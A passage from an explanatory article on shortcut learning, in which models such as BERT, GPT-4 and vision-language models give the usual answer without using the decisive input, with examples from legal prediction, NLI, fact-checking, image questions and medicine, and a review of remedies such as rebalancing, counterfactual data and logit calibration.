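| 2016 | 64 | 75 | 66 | 82 |
| 2017 | 65 | 78 | 66 | 84 |
| 2018 | 66 | 78 | 67 | 83 |
| 2019 | 65 | 79 | 64 | 92 |
| 2020 | 61 | 62 | 60 | 56 |

In 2019, always predicting a violation would have been right in 57.6 percent of cases. The three models beat that by less than ten points when they used the earlier documents, with accuracies of 61 to 67 percent. With the later documents, their accuracies were 79 to 92 percent.

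The later texts were slightly longer, so Medvedeva and colleagues shortened them and retested the simple classifier. Its scores hardly changed, and they concluded that the final ruling affects how the Court formulates the facts. But the later texts also contain more information, because a judgment includes what the Court learned from the state, while a communicated case gives only the applicant's side. As Watson and colleagues also point out, some of the gap between the two scores could come from relevant facts missing from the earlier texts.

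Document layout could explain some of it too. Medvedeva and colleagues labelled cases as non-violations if the Court had found them inadmissible on their merits, so their models may have been able to use the same standard sentence that Santosh and colleagues found.

That might explain the results for 2020, when the advantage of the later documents disappeared. That year, BERT correctly identified 92 percent of non-violations from the final texts but only 38 percent of violations. This would happen if violation judgments had begun to look like inadmissible cases, for example because the Court had moved the sentence about legal representation into the facts section. This is a conjecture, since Medvedeva and colleagues could not explain the results and believed that the format had not changed. Someone could test it by removing that sentence from every year's cases and retraining the models.

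### Classification after the fact, or useful signal?

Medvedeva and McBride argue that most research on predicting judgments doesn't predict anything. They point out that a lawyer can already read the result of a decided case in the judgment. Of the 171 papers they reviewed, only 12, or 7 percent, used data suitable for prediction. Those 12 reported accuracies of 56 to 79 percent, while papers that used finished judgments sometimes reported 98 or 99 percent.

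Medvedeva, Wieling and Vols (2023), in *Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions*, propose names for three tasks. Outcome identification means finding the result in a judgment that states it. Outcome-based judgement categorisation means sorting finished judgments by result, and outcome forecasting means predicting a result that is still unknown. Watson and colleagues' retrained model does outcome-based categorisation, because it still sorts finished judgments even after its input is cleaned.

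Watson and colleagues accept much of this criticism but argue that, because earlier documents are rarely available, researchers can still use finished judgments if they check them for leakage. Medvedeva and McBride also allow researchers to train models on finished judgments, as long as they test the models on documents that existed before the decision.

Documents filed before a case's result is recorded can help predict that result. In *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026) used 835,190 filings and orders from 102,721 American civil cases to predict whether the plaintiff would win, lose or settle. They excluded the document that recorded the result and anything else filed that day or later, and tested the model on more recent cases than those it was trained on. The model was right for 61 percent of documents, compared with 45 percent for always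 predicting a settlement. When it gave a win or a loss a probability above 90 percent, it was right 95 to 97 percent of the time, but it was that confident for only about one document in twenty.

Much of that signal came from the kind of case. A version that used only basic information, such as the court, the area of law, the types of party and the stage of the case, was right for 58 percent of documents. Adding the text, the results of similar cases and the records of judges and law firms raised accuracy by only three percentage points overall, but by nine among easier cases.

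Stiglitz (2026), in *The Predictable Court*, used a model to forecast US Supreme Court decisions from filings and oral arguments. For the term that began in October 2024, the model correctly predicted 82 percent of case outcomes and 74 percent of justices' votes. The leading crowd of human forecasters correctly predicted 76 percent of outcomes and 80 percent of votes. One term contains few cases, so the model's lead on outcomes may not last, but it performed well above chance without using any text from the decisions.

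Some high scores in this field may therefore reflect real predictive ability, but a score on finished judgments can't show how much. Medvedeva and McBride recommend predicting the outcomes of pending cases and waiting for the courts to decide them. This would also keep a language model from relying on a memorized judgment or later commentary on it, a risk that Watson and colleagues raise. The model could still rely on which state is accused or the type of claim, so researchers would still have to change the facts and see whether the forecast changed to find out whether the model used them.

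## Where else have models answered without looking?

Models have answered without using the decisive input in tests of reading, fact-checking, image recognition and medicine. They often scored well until researchers changed the test so that the usual answer was no longer a good guess. Some of these failures are now less common. For example, few newer models answer "yes" to nearly every question on the picture test where researchers first found that problem. But in 2026, when pictures showed an unusual number of something, models still gave the usual number about two in five times.

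### Judging a sentence without its premise

ContractNLI is a dataset for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a premise supports a hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. SNLI, another such dataset, has about 550,000 examples whose premises are photo captions. Crowd workers wrote one hypothesis of each kind for each caption, so the three answers are almost equally common and a model that always gives the same answer scores only 34 percent.

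Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, using only single words and word pairs. It got 67 percent right. On MultiNLI, a similar collection with more varied premises, it got about 53 percent right, compared with 35 percent for always guessing the most common label.

The crowd workers had left clues in their wording. To contradict a caption, they often wrote "nobody" or "no", or described someone sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. To write a sentence that the caption neither supported nor contradicted, they added a reason or purpose. To write one that the caption supported, they replaced "dog" with "animal" or deleted words. The instructions may have encouraged this, because their example turned two dogs running through a field into "animals outdoors" and into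 puppies running "to catch a stick".

Gururangan and colleagues then split the test into easy examples, which the hypothesis-only classifier had got right, and hard ones, which it had got wrong. The best of three full models scored 93.4 percent on the easy examples and 72.7 percent on the hard ones. The researchers conclude that such models rely heavily on the clues. The gap supports this, but the score on the hard examples shows that the model also used the premise much of the time. If it had followed only the clues the classifier used, it would have scored zero on those examples, because the classifier got them all wrong.

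Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran a similar test on ten collections. Their hypothesis-only network picked up clues in six of them and beat the majority-class baseline. On one of the six, it scored 86.6 percent, higher than the best published result from a model that had the premise (80.6 percent). On the other four, it found no usable clues and gave the most common label every time. In one of those four, 85 percent of the test examples have the same label, so this constant answer still scores 85 percent.

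Having language models write the hypotheses doesn't solve the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that hypothesis-only classifiers also did well on sentences from three language models. A classifier trained on one model's sentences did much better on the other models' sentences than on those in SNLI, so the models' sentences may share patterns of wording. Legal tests such as CLAUSE and LJPIV could have the same problem, because language models wrote CLAUSE's altered contracts and LJPIV's innocent cases. Researchers still train hypothesis-only models because of these biases, as in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026).

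### An argument and its opposite

BERT's performance collapsed more completely on a test of argument comprehension. Each question gives a claim, such as "Google is not a harmful monopoly", and a reason, such as "People can choose not to use Google". The model has to choose the assumption that connects them. In this example, the correct assumption is "Other search engines don't redirect to Google", and the wrong one is "All other search engines redirect to Google".

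Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, tested whether BERT could choose which of two assumptions supported a claim. In its best run, it got 77 percent right, three points below the average for people without training. But it got up to 71 percent right when given the assumptions without the claim, so it couldn't know what the right one was supposed to support. One clue was the word "not", which appeared in only one of the two assumptions in 64 percent of the examples. That assumption was correct 61 percent of the time.

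To remove these clues, Niven and Kao added a copy of each test example with the claim negated. If the claim is that Google is a harmful monopoly, the other assumption becomes the correct one. Each assumption is then right once and wrong once, so a model can't pick the correct one from its wording alone. BERT's best score fell to 53 percent, and its average was 50.

Niven and Kao conclude that BERT "has learned nothing about argument comprehension". That is fair for this training set, which had only 1,210 examples, but BERT might have learned more from a larger or better one. The 50 percent average also doesn't show whether BERT chose the same assumption for a claim and its negation or chose at random. Measuring pair consistency would distinguish the two.

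BERT beat chance when the training data also included negated copies, but Niven and Kao attribute this to new clues in the combinations of claims and assumptions.

### Checking a claim without the evidence

A fact-checking model should compare a claim with the evidence. FEVER, a popular dataset for training such models, pairs claims with evidence from Wikipedia that supports the claim, refutes it or doesn't settle it. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (2019), Schuster, Shah and colleagues gave BERT only the claims, and it still got 61.7 percent right, against a baseline of 33.3 percent.

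The annotators had made false claims by altering true ones, often by negating them. In the training data, 83 percent of the uses of "did not" and 88 percent of the uses of "failed to" were in refuted claims. "Failed to" was also one of the revealing phrases in the employment judgments that Watson and colleagues studied, where the writers likewise knew the answer before they chose their words.

General knowledge might also have helped, since some claims are easy to judge without evidence. To check, Schuster and colleagues trained two versions of another claim-only network. The version that started with word representations learned from a large body of text scored 57.3 percent, and the one that started with random numbers scored 54.1 percent, so general knowledge probably wasn't the main reason.

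Schuster and colleagues then built a symmetric test set. For each original claim and its evidence, they wrote a second claim and second evidence that contradicted the first, and combined them in all four ways:

| Claim | Evidence: Aristotle joined Plato's Academy in Athens | Evidence: Aristotle never visited Athens |
|---|---|---|
| Aristotle spent time in Athens | Supported | Refuted |
| Aristotle did not visit Athens | Refuted | Supported |

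A model that uses only the claim gives the same answer across each row, so half its answers are right. A model that ignores the evidence and relies on what it learned about the real Aristotle also gets half right.

BERT's accuracy fell from 86.2 percent on ordinary supported and refuted claims to 58.3 percent on the new ones, and two other models that read the evidence also scored below 60 percent. Two people who labelled a sample of 285 new pairs agreed with the intended answers 94 percent of the time, so the pairs weren't especially hard for people.

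Testing the model with the evidence withheld would have given a milder warning. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports that RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, got 79.1 percent of supported and refuted claims right without the evidence and 92.2 percent with it. This 13-point gain shows that the evidence helped, but not what the model would do if the evidence and the wording of the claim suggested different answers. Even after later repairs, models still made many errors on the symmetric test, where the best score listed in *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) is 66.25 percent.

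A fact-checker that relies on the claim alone also misses changes in the facts. Schuster and colleagues give the example of a claim that the tennis player Simona Halep had failed to win Wimbledon, which was true until July 2019. The correct answer to a question about a contract can likewise change when the company updates its terms.

### Did large language models grow out of it?

Larger models did better than BERT on some of these problems, but some still took shortcuts in 2024. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested eight language models with Shortcut Suite, a set of inference tests covering six shortcuts.

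One of these shortcuts is to assume that a premise supports any sequence of words it contains. "The authors in front of the senators contacted the artists" contains the words "the senators contacted the artists", but it was the authors who contacted the artists. The table shows how often five of the models were right when the premise supported such a hypothesis and when it didn't. Balanced accuracy is calculated from the other two columns.

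| Model | Supported | Not supported | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 95.8% | 73.5% | 85% |
| Gemini-Pro | 88.6% | 48.6% | 69% |
| Mistral-7B | 57.9% | 73.9% | 66% |
| LLaMA2-Chat-13B | 99.7% | 6.0% | 53% |
| ChatGLM3-6B, with three worked examples | 100% | 0% | 50% |

ChatGLM3-6B gave a constant answer and LLaMA2-Chat-13B nearly did. GPT-4 and Gemini-Pro had a lean towards "supported", while Mistral-7B leaned the other way.

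Worked examples in the prompt sometimes made the shortcut worse. LLaMA2-Chat-70B got 53.8 percent of the unsupported hypotheses right without examples and 3.1 percent with three examples. Asking for step-by-step reasoning generally helped, but it lowered GPT-4's score on the unsupported hypotheses from 73.5 to 61.3 percent.

In another test, Yuan and colleagues added a true but irrelevant statement containing a negative word, such as "and green is not red", to each hypothesis. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.6 to 54.3 percent. They attribute such falls to a learned link between negative words and particular labels. But a premise about the Old Testament contains nothing about colours, so a careful reader might also be unsure whether it supports the whole sentence. GPT-4's accuracy fell to 67.4 percent when the added phrases had no negative word, such as "red is red". Some of the fall to 54.3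 percent could therefore be a reaction to strange text.

All eight models are now old, and these scores say little about how current ones would do. The most recent evidence comes from pictures.

### Questions about pictures

In visual question answering, a model receives a photograph and a question about it. The people who wrote the questions for VQA, a widely used dataset, could see the photographs, so they tended to ask about things that were there. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) report in *Making the V in VQA Matter* that for questions beginning "Do you see a", a model could score 87 percent by answering "yes" without reading the rest of the question or looking at the photograph. "Tennis" was the right answer to 41 percent of questions beginning "What sport is".

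The usual answer depended on how the question began. It was "yes" for questions that began "Is there a clock" and "no" for those that began "Is the man standing", so making each answer equally common across the whole dataset wouldn't have fixed the problem. Goyal and colleagues therefore balanced each question separately. They showed workers a question, its answer and 24 photographs similar to the original. The workers picked one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. The balanced dataset became the second version, VQA v2.

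The workers couldn't find a suitable photograph for 22 percent of the questions. It is hard to find a banana that isn't yellow, for instance. For about 9 percent, the new photograph had the same answer as the old one.

The table compares a model that received only the question with the best of the three models that Goyal and colleagues tested. Both had trained on the original, unbalanced data.

| | Original test | Balanced test |
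|---|---|---|
| Question only | 48.2% | 41.4% |
| Question and picture | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Gain from the picture | 12.2 points | 12.8 points |

Goyal and colleagues take the lower scores on the balanced test as evidence that the models had been exploiting the usual answers. The bottom row supports this, because seeing the picture raised scores by about the same amount on both tests. The better model lost roughly as many points as the question-only model, and those points had come from guessing. When both models trained on the full balanced dataset, the gain from the picture rose to about 16 points.

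### "Is there a chair in the image?"

Some early models that combined language and vision answered "yes" to almost everything. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, introduced a test called POPE, which asks whether an object is in a photograph. It uses 500 photographs, with three questions about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent. These are the results when the absent objects were chosen at random:

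| Model | "Yes" answers | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiModal-GPT | 100% | 50.0% | 66.7% |
| mPLUG-Owl | 96.2% | 53.3% | 68.1% |
| LLaVA | 95.4% | 54.4% | 68.7% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 54.8% | 77.8% | 78.9% |
| InstructBLIP | 55.2% | 88.7% | 89.3% |

Li and colleagues mainly use F1 to score models, and a model that always answers "yes" gets an F1 of 66.7 percent on this test. Someone who saw only the F1 scores might think LLaVA was mediocre, when it had given nearly the same answer to every question.

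The better models also did worse on a harder version of the test, where the absent objects were those that most often appear alongside the objects in the photograph, such as a keyboard when there is a mouse. InstructBLIP's accuracy fell to 74.4 percent, and its share of "yes" answers rose to 69 percent. It was using the picture partly to predict what else would usually be there. A model that reads contracts could make a similar mistake if it finds a liability clause and answers that there is also an arbitration clause because the two often appear together.

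Newer models do much better on POPE. *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) tested 17 open models, and each answered "yes" between 40 and 59 percent of the time on average. Three successors to LLaVA were close to 50 percent. Many of the models were right more than 90 percent of the time about both present and absent objects, so the test can no longer distinguish between them well.

The benchmark also contained one-sided errors. When Neuhaus and Hein rechecked the photographs, 9.3 percent of the "yes" labels were wrong, compared with 1.7 percent of the "no" labels. In one photograph, the supposed motorcycle was a scooter. Such errors raise the scores of models that answer "yes" too readily. After the corrections, the model in first place dropped to tenth.

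A model that scores well on POPE may still answer "yes" too often on harder questions. In *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026) tested LLaVA-1.5, a 2023 model, on pairs of questions with opposite answers. On three of their six tests, it answered "yes" more than 90 percent of the time, though only about half of the correct answers were "yes". In two of these tests, the captions to be checked were nearly identical, and in one they differed only in word order. Chan and colleagues suggest that the model relies on a rough impression of its input, which may be enough to recognise a landmark but not to tell such captions apart.

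### A dog with five legs

Altered pictures test whether a model can report something that conflicts with what it knows. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) added a leg to animals and a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, and made similar changes to flags, chessboards and other familiar things. The five models they tested, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, scored 100 percent on questions about the unaltered pictures. On the altered ones, their average accuracy was 17 percent, and 76 percent of their answers were the ones that would have been right for the unaltered pictures. On questions about animals' legs, their accuracy was 2 percent.

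The models seemed to receive the information they needed. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of a model's image-processing component, and it could tell the leg counts apart with 95 percent accuracy. An and colleagues similarly found that their charge-prediction models represented the elements of a crime but often failed to use them. Removing the background from Vo and colleagues' images raised average accuracy from 17 to 38 percent, perhaps because the models no longer recognised the subject so easily.

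Not all of the errors show that models prefer the familiar answer. Counting was hard in some of the pictures, such as one of a game board with an extra row, and people with limited time scored only about 45 percent on some parts of the test.

Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*, dealt with this problem by using mostly small counts and checking that people found them easy. One of their 554 pairs of pictures shows a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four. The majority vote of people who saw each picture for a few seconds was right for 98.9 percent of the normal pictures and 97.5 percent of the altered ones. The average accuracy of 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Sonnet 5, fell from 91.6 percent on the normal pictures to 49.5 percent on the altered ones.

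Of the models' wrong answers, 77 percent were the normal count, whereas errors from poor counting should have been spread over different numbers. Sonnet 5 had the highest score on the normal pictures, 96.9 percent, but scored only 47.5 percent on the altered ones. Two open models with lower scores on the normal pictures did much better on the altered ones, at 62 and 65 percent, so the ordinary test ranked these models in the wrong order for judging how well they handle altered pictures.

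The models were especially likely to overlook a missing part. They gave the normal count for 64 to 67 percent of pictures with a part removed, compared with 22 to 36 percent of pictures with a part added. It is worth testing whether models also overlook omissions in contracts, where an omission can be as costly as an unusual clause, as it was in the casino dispute.

Warning the models that some pictures had been altered, and telling them to count only what they saw, raised average accuracy on the altered pictures by only 4.3 points. Turning on reasoning raised it by 3.8 points for the four models tested, all of them open. The two closed models in the main test ran without reasoning, so the results may understate how well the strongest current systems can do, especially when they can take time to reason or zoom in on part of a picture.

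### Which hospital took the X-ray?

A medical model can predict pneumonia from an X-ray without looking for signs of the disease. Hospitals differ in their equipment and in how they process images, and those differences can reveal where an X-ray came from. If one hospital has far more patients with pneumonia than another, the model can make a good guess at the diagnosis by recognising the hospital.

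Suppose two hospitals each supply 1,000 X-rays, and pneumonia appears in 300 from the first and 10 from the second. A model that recognises only the hospital gives every X-ray from the first a higher risk score than any from the second. If one X-ray with pneumonia and one without are picked at random, the model scores the one with pneumonia higher about 78 percent of the time, counting ties as half. Within either hospital, it would do no better than chance.

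Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied this problem in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American institutions to test whether models trained at some hospitals would work at others, and showed that a model could use the hospital as a cue for pneumonia.

The same problem appeared in models meant to detect COVID-19. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports that models did well on new X-rays from the hospitals that supplied their training data, but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospital systems. Training on X-rays from a single region, which the researchers had expected to help, led to a similar loss. The original score was therefore a poor guide to how the model would perform elsewhere, though the drop alone doesn't prove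 that the model used a shortcut, since patients at another hospital may be sicker or have different illnesses.

An input-withheld baseline would not detect this shortcut, just as it would not detect outcome leakage, because withholding the X-ray removes the cue along with the evidence of disease. Testing the model at a new hospital is more informative. The legal equivalent is to test on contracts from other companies or cases from other courts. Jeong and Lee's fine-tuned model, for example, did well on one collection of Chinese cases and badly on another.

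Medical test sets have also contained clues to the answers. MedNLI pairs clinical premises with hypotheses, and *MedNLI Is Not Immune* (2021) reports that a classifier given only the hypotheses scored 62.6 percent, compared with 33.3 percent for guessing.

*Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* reports that four models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored between 95.6 and 97.2 percent on 793 questions from Japan's national medical examination. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) point out that a model could get near-perfect scores either by reasoning through a case or by matching patterns from its training data. A model that only matches patterns could fail when a patient's case is unusual, so they compared reasoning models with standard ones to investigate.

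Altering a question can help show whether a model read it or just gave the usual answer. If the usual treatment for an infection is penicillin, a tester could add that the patient is allergic to it and check whether the model chooses another drug. A doctor would have to confirm that the new answer is correct and that the allergy doesn't change the answer to any other part of the question.

### What carries over to law

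The designs of these tests apply to law better than their numerical results do. A tester can balance each legal question by looking for a similar contract with a different answer, as VQA v2 does with pictures, but such a contract may not always exist. Newman and Sawicki found hardly any AI contracts that promised to cover the user's copyright losses, so a tester who needed many examples of that promise would have to write some.

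Correct answers are much harder to get in law. Alzahrani and colleagues could ask 25 people to look at each picture, because almost anyone can count a rabbit's ears. A contract question may need a lawyer to read the whole document, and lawyers don't always agree, as Watson and colleagues found when they had their phrases checked. Legal tests are therefore likely to be smaller and contain more mistakes. If hurried lawyers tend to give the usual answer when a clause is unclear, their mistakes will favour models that do the same, just as the errors in POPE favoured models that answered "yes".

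One edit to a contract can also change the answers to several questions, whereas giving a rabbit two more ears doesn't change how many legs it has. Suppose a tester removes customers' right to cancel within fourteen days. This may also change whether they can get a refund, whether the company can charge them for the next month and when it has to delete their data. If the tester updates only the answer about cancellation, a model that reads the contract correctly will lose marks on the other three questions. A lawyer should instead check every question about the contract and mark which answers the edit changes. The test can then also check that the model doesn't change the other answers.

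## Which repairs make a model use the document?

Training a model on more natural examples of the unusual answer is the most promising way to make it use the document. Correcting its output scores helps only if it already reads the document but leans towards the usual answer. Asking it to quote the governing clause makes the answer easier to check, but the model may still have answered from memory.

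### Rebalancing the training data

A developer can make the unusual answer count for more during training. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, compare three ways to do this. In a collection with 90 contracts that refuse refunds and 10 that grant them, the developer could:

- keep the 10 refund contracts and only 10 of the refusals (subsetting)
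- keep all 100 but draw a refund contract half the time (upsampling)
- keep all 100 and multiply the loss on each refund contract by nine (upweighting)

All three repairs remove the reward for giving the same answer to every document. With the weights of nine, the best constant prediction is fifty-fifty. Its average loss is 0.693 instead of 0.325, so reading the document can reduce the loss by more.

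But the model still has only ten refund contracts to learn from. Subsetting throws away 80 refusals, and the other two methods emphasise the same ten clauses so heavily that the model may memorise them, as Mustapha and colleagues' networks did. Reweighting is impossible when a collection has no acquittals, as with CAIL2018.

Upweighting can also lose its effect as training continues. In *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020) point out that weights make little difference once a model fits its training data perfectly, because multiplying a loss of zero by any weight still gives zero. According to Zhao and Thrampoulidis, reweighting works if you stop training early.

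The answers have to be balanced within each question. Otherwise a model can still score well by learning the usual answer to each one, as it can with ContractNLI's 17 statements.

Rebalancing also teaches the model a fifty-fifty prior, when real contracts may still refuse refunds nine times in ten. The model will then say too often that a refund is allowed when the wording is unclear. Lu and colleagues' model overcorrected in this way after training mostly on cases with insufficient evidence.

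### Training on counterfactual pairs

Counterfactual pairs seem better than reweighting for teaching a model to use the document, because the two versions in each pair differ only in the clause that decides the answer. The pairs work well as tests, but the evidence for training on them is weaker.

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained RoBERTa on two sets of 8,300 SNLI examples. One set contained ordinary examples, and the other contained 1,700 originals plus edited versions of them by Kaushik and colleagues. On MultiNLI, whose texts are more varied, training on the edited set gave better results than training on the 1,700 originals alone, but no better than training on the ordinary set. One reason may be that edited versions repeat most of the original. The edited set had only about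 70 percent as many distinct phrases of two to four words as the ordinary set.

A model trained on the edited set did worse than one trained on the 1,700 originals alone in a test that adds "and false is not true" to every hypothesis. The phrase introduces a negative word but doesn't change the correct answer. Huang and colleagues suspect that the edits strengthened the link between negative words and contradiction.

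*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) argues that a model learns from the features that editors change, but that this may prevent it from learning useful features they leave alone. The edits can also strengthen existing misleading patterns. If every editor reverses a refund clause by swapping "no refund" for "full refund", a model can answer correctly by recognising those two phrases, without learning that "we will return your payment" means the same as "full refund", or how to compare six days with fourteen.

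Gains on edited legal cases have carried over poorly to natural ones. For example, a model trained on rewritten innocent cases did badly on Jeong and Lee's real acquittals.

Still, Huang and colleagues' comparison depends on a developer being able to collect as many ordinary examples as edited ones. That isn't possible for acquittals in China, or for AI providers' promises to cover a user's copyright losses. In these cases, edited documents may be the only practical source of training examples. Taking the reversed clauses from many companies would add variety, and the developer should keep the natural examples for testing.

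Du and colleagues note that refining a dataset removes only the biases that somebody has recognised. Masking phrases that give away a judgment's outcome has the same limit.

### Training for the group with the worst results

Another approach is to change the objective of training. In 2019 Sagawa and colleagues proposed group distributionally robust optimisation, which divides the training examples into groups and reduces the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

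objective = the largest of the groups' average losses

Suppose the average loss is 0.1 on refusals and 2.3 on refund contracts. With nine refusals for every refund contract, ordinary training reduces the overall average, which is 0.32. The group method reduces the loss of the worst group, so it focuses on refund contracts until another group has a higher loss. This requires a group label for every training example. It also shares a weakness with reweighting, because once a model fits every training example perfectly, no group has any loss left to reduce.

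Kirichenko and colleagues proposed a method in 2022 that needs fewer group labels. The developer trains the network normally, then keeps everything except the last layer, which turns the network's internal features into an answer. The developer trains a new last layer on a smaller, separate set with equal numbers of examples from each group, so only that set needs group labels.

Later researchers reported gains even when the separate set was as unbalanced as the original training data. Hill and colleagues investigated why, using bird photographs, celebrity faces, online comments and MultiNLI. They varied the balance of both sets and measured accuracy on the worst-performing group. Retraining the last layer generally helped only when the separate set was better balanced than the original data, and the results were similar to training a whole network at the same balance. The benefit therefore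 came mainly from the balanced examples, although a small set is easier to balance than a large one.

Training on equal numbers of each answer may not be enough to make a model use the document. MultiNLI's three answers are already equally common, but negative words often appear in contradictions. Retraining the last layer on MultiNLI without group labels did no better than ordinary training.

A new last layer can use only features that the network has already learned, so it couldn't help a model that had never learned to compare dates. It might have helped An and colleagues' charge-prediction models, which often failed to use information they contained about the elements of a crime. Hill and colleagues tested the method on an image model and BERT, so it's still unclear how much it would help a modern language model with contracts.

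### Subtracting the prior

Logit adjustment leaves the trained model alone and corrects its answers. A model gives each possible answer a score, called a logit. Menon and colleagues subtract the logarithm of how common the answer was in training:

adjusted score = score − τ × ln(frequency of the answer)

Here τ is 1 if the model's probabilities are accurate, and the developer can tune it if they aren't. If the company's answer is nine times as common as the consumer's, the adjustment with τ = 1 subtracts ln 9, or about 2.20, from the lead of the company's answer. Suppose an ambiguous refund clause gives the company's answer a lead of 1.5. After the adjustment, that answer is behind by 0.7, so the model answers in the consumer's favour.

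A lead of 1.5 means odds of about 4.5 to 1 for the company. Since the model started at 9 to 1, the clause must have favoured the consumer by 2 to 1. Subtracting the prior leaves only the evidence from the clause. If the model's probabilities are accurate, this correction gives the best possible balanced accuracy.

Subtracting the full prior doesn't minimize mistakes on ordinary contracts. If refusals are nine times as common and the odds of 4.5 to 1 against the consumer are right, answering for the consumer will be wrong about 82 percent of the time. A customer who would rather send a pointless email than miss a refund may accept that. A developer who only wants to correct an exaggerated prior should subtract less. For a model that assumes 50 to 1 when the truth is 9 to 1, the right amount is ln(50/9), or about 1.71.

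The correction doesn't make a model read the contract, because it subtracts the same amount for every contract. The invented scores below show how much two models favor the company, one that leans toward it but still reads the contract and one that ignores the contract.

| Contract | Leaning model, before | Leaning model, after | Non-reading model, before | Non-reading model, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
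| Plainly refuses refunds | 5.0 | 2.8 | 1.5 | −0.7 |
| Grants refunds in murky wording | 1.5 | −0.7 | 1.5 | −0.7 |
| Plainly grants refunds | −2.0 | −4.2 | 1.5 | −0.7 |

The leaning model now gets all three right. The other model has switched from always answering for the company to always answering for the consumer. Its accuracy would fall from 90 percent to 10 percent on a set of contracts where nine in ten refuse refunds.

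Logit adjustment can also fail when the rare examples in training don't represent the ones the model will see in use. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) explains that the method assumes documents with a given answer look the same in training and in use, and argues that this is unsafe for rare answers because a few examples can't cover the variety of real cases. For example, ten refund clauses from similar companies wouldn't show the model how much refund clauses vary.

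Subtracting the full prior can lower overall accuracy if the developer has already rebalanced the data. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) tested this on images in 100 categories, the most common of which had 100 times as many examples as the rarest. Adding balanced sampling to logit adjustment raised accuracy on the rare categories from 26.1 to 31.4 percent, but lowered it on the common ones from 62.4 to 48.7 percent. Overall accuracy fell from 47.2 to 45.0 percent.

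### Estimating the lean without the training data

Someone using a ready-made language model usually doesn't know how common each answer was in its training data. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) estimate the model's bias toward particular answers by giving it an input with no content, such as "N/A". They call the method contextual calibration.

In one example, the prompt contains one negative and one positive film review, followed by "N/A". GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8 percent chance of being positive. The correction divides each answer's probability by the probability that answer received for "N/A". If the model rates a real review 60 percent positive, the results are 0.60 / 0.618 = 0.97 for positive and 0.40 / 0.382 = 1.05 for negative, so the answer becomes negative. This raises the threshold for "positive" from 50 to 61.8 percent.

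Correcting for a model's lean toward certain answers raised the average accuracy of GPT-2 and GPT-3 by as much as 30 percentage points. This was possible because the models could often tell the inputs apart despite their lean. With one prompt, GPT-3 called too many reviews positive, but it would have been right 94 percent of the time if a review had counted as positive only when GPT-3 gave that label a probability above 68 percent. A tester could replace a contract with "N/A" and measure the lean separately for each question.

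Contextual calibration hasn't always worked so well on newer models. Guo and Yuan (2026), in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, gave five models with 8 to 9 billion parameters a balanced set of example sentences, each labelled with one of two words. In 45 of 86 combinations of model and word pair, the model chose the same word almost every time. Calibration repaired only 16 of these.

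Guo and Yuan also tried batch calibration, which subtracts one word's average lead over the other across a batch of test sentences. It restored an even split between the two words in all 45 cases, but good accuracy in only 36. In those 36, the scores already distinguished the sentences, and only the threshold was wrong. In the other nine, the corrected scores contained no useful information about the sentence. Before calibration, all 45 would have looked like constant answers to someone who saw only the model's words.

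Batch calibration is better for diagnosis than for everyday use. It works when the two answers are equally common, but in a batch of mostly one-sided contracts it removes a lead that the documents justify. Suppose a model reads the contracts correctly and puts the company ahead by 3 on 90 that refuse refunds and behind by 3 on 10 that promise them. Batch calibration subtracts the average lead of 2.4, so a slightly less clear refusal with a lead of 2 would be misread as a promise of a refund. *TriCalRAG* (2026), a benchmark for diagnosing faults in computer systems, also uses the two calibration methods to investigate why predictions are one-sided.

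Changing the answer words is sometimes enough to make a model use the document. LLaDA, one of the models Guo and Yuan tested, used "strong" and "weak" about equally often when labeling film reviews. When the labels were "kind" and "cruel", it answered "kind" for every review. Braun's results for "Cap" and "Uncapped" suggest that contract questions can have the same problem.

No change of threshold can help when the scores point the wrong way. Gundem, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning*, illustrate this with a model that is right 30 percent of the time on a two-answer task. Moving the threshold raises its accuracy to 50 percent at most. Their method also multiplies the score:

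corrected lead = w × original lead + b

A negative w reverses the model's preferences, which raises accuracy in the example to 80 percent. A tester could also fit w and b to labelled contracts to help diagnose a contract model. A w near zero suggests that the scores contain little information from the text. A clearly positive w with a large b suggests a shifted threshold.

### Asking for the clause and the reasoning

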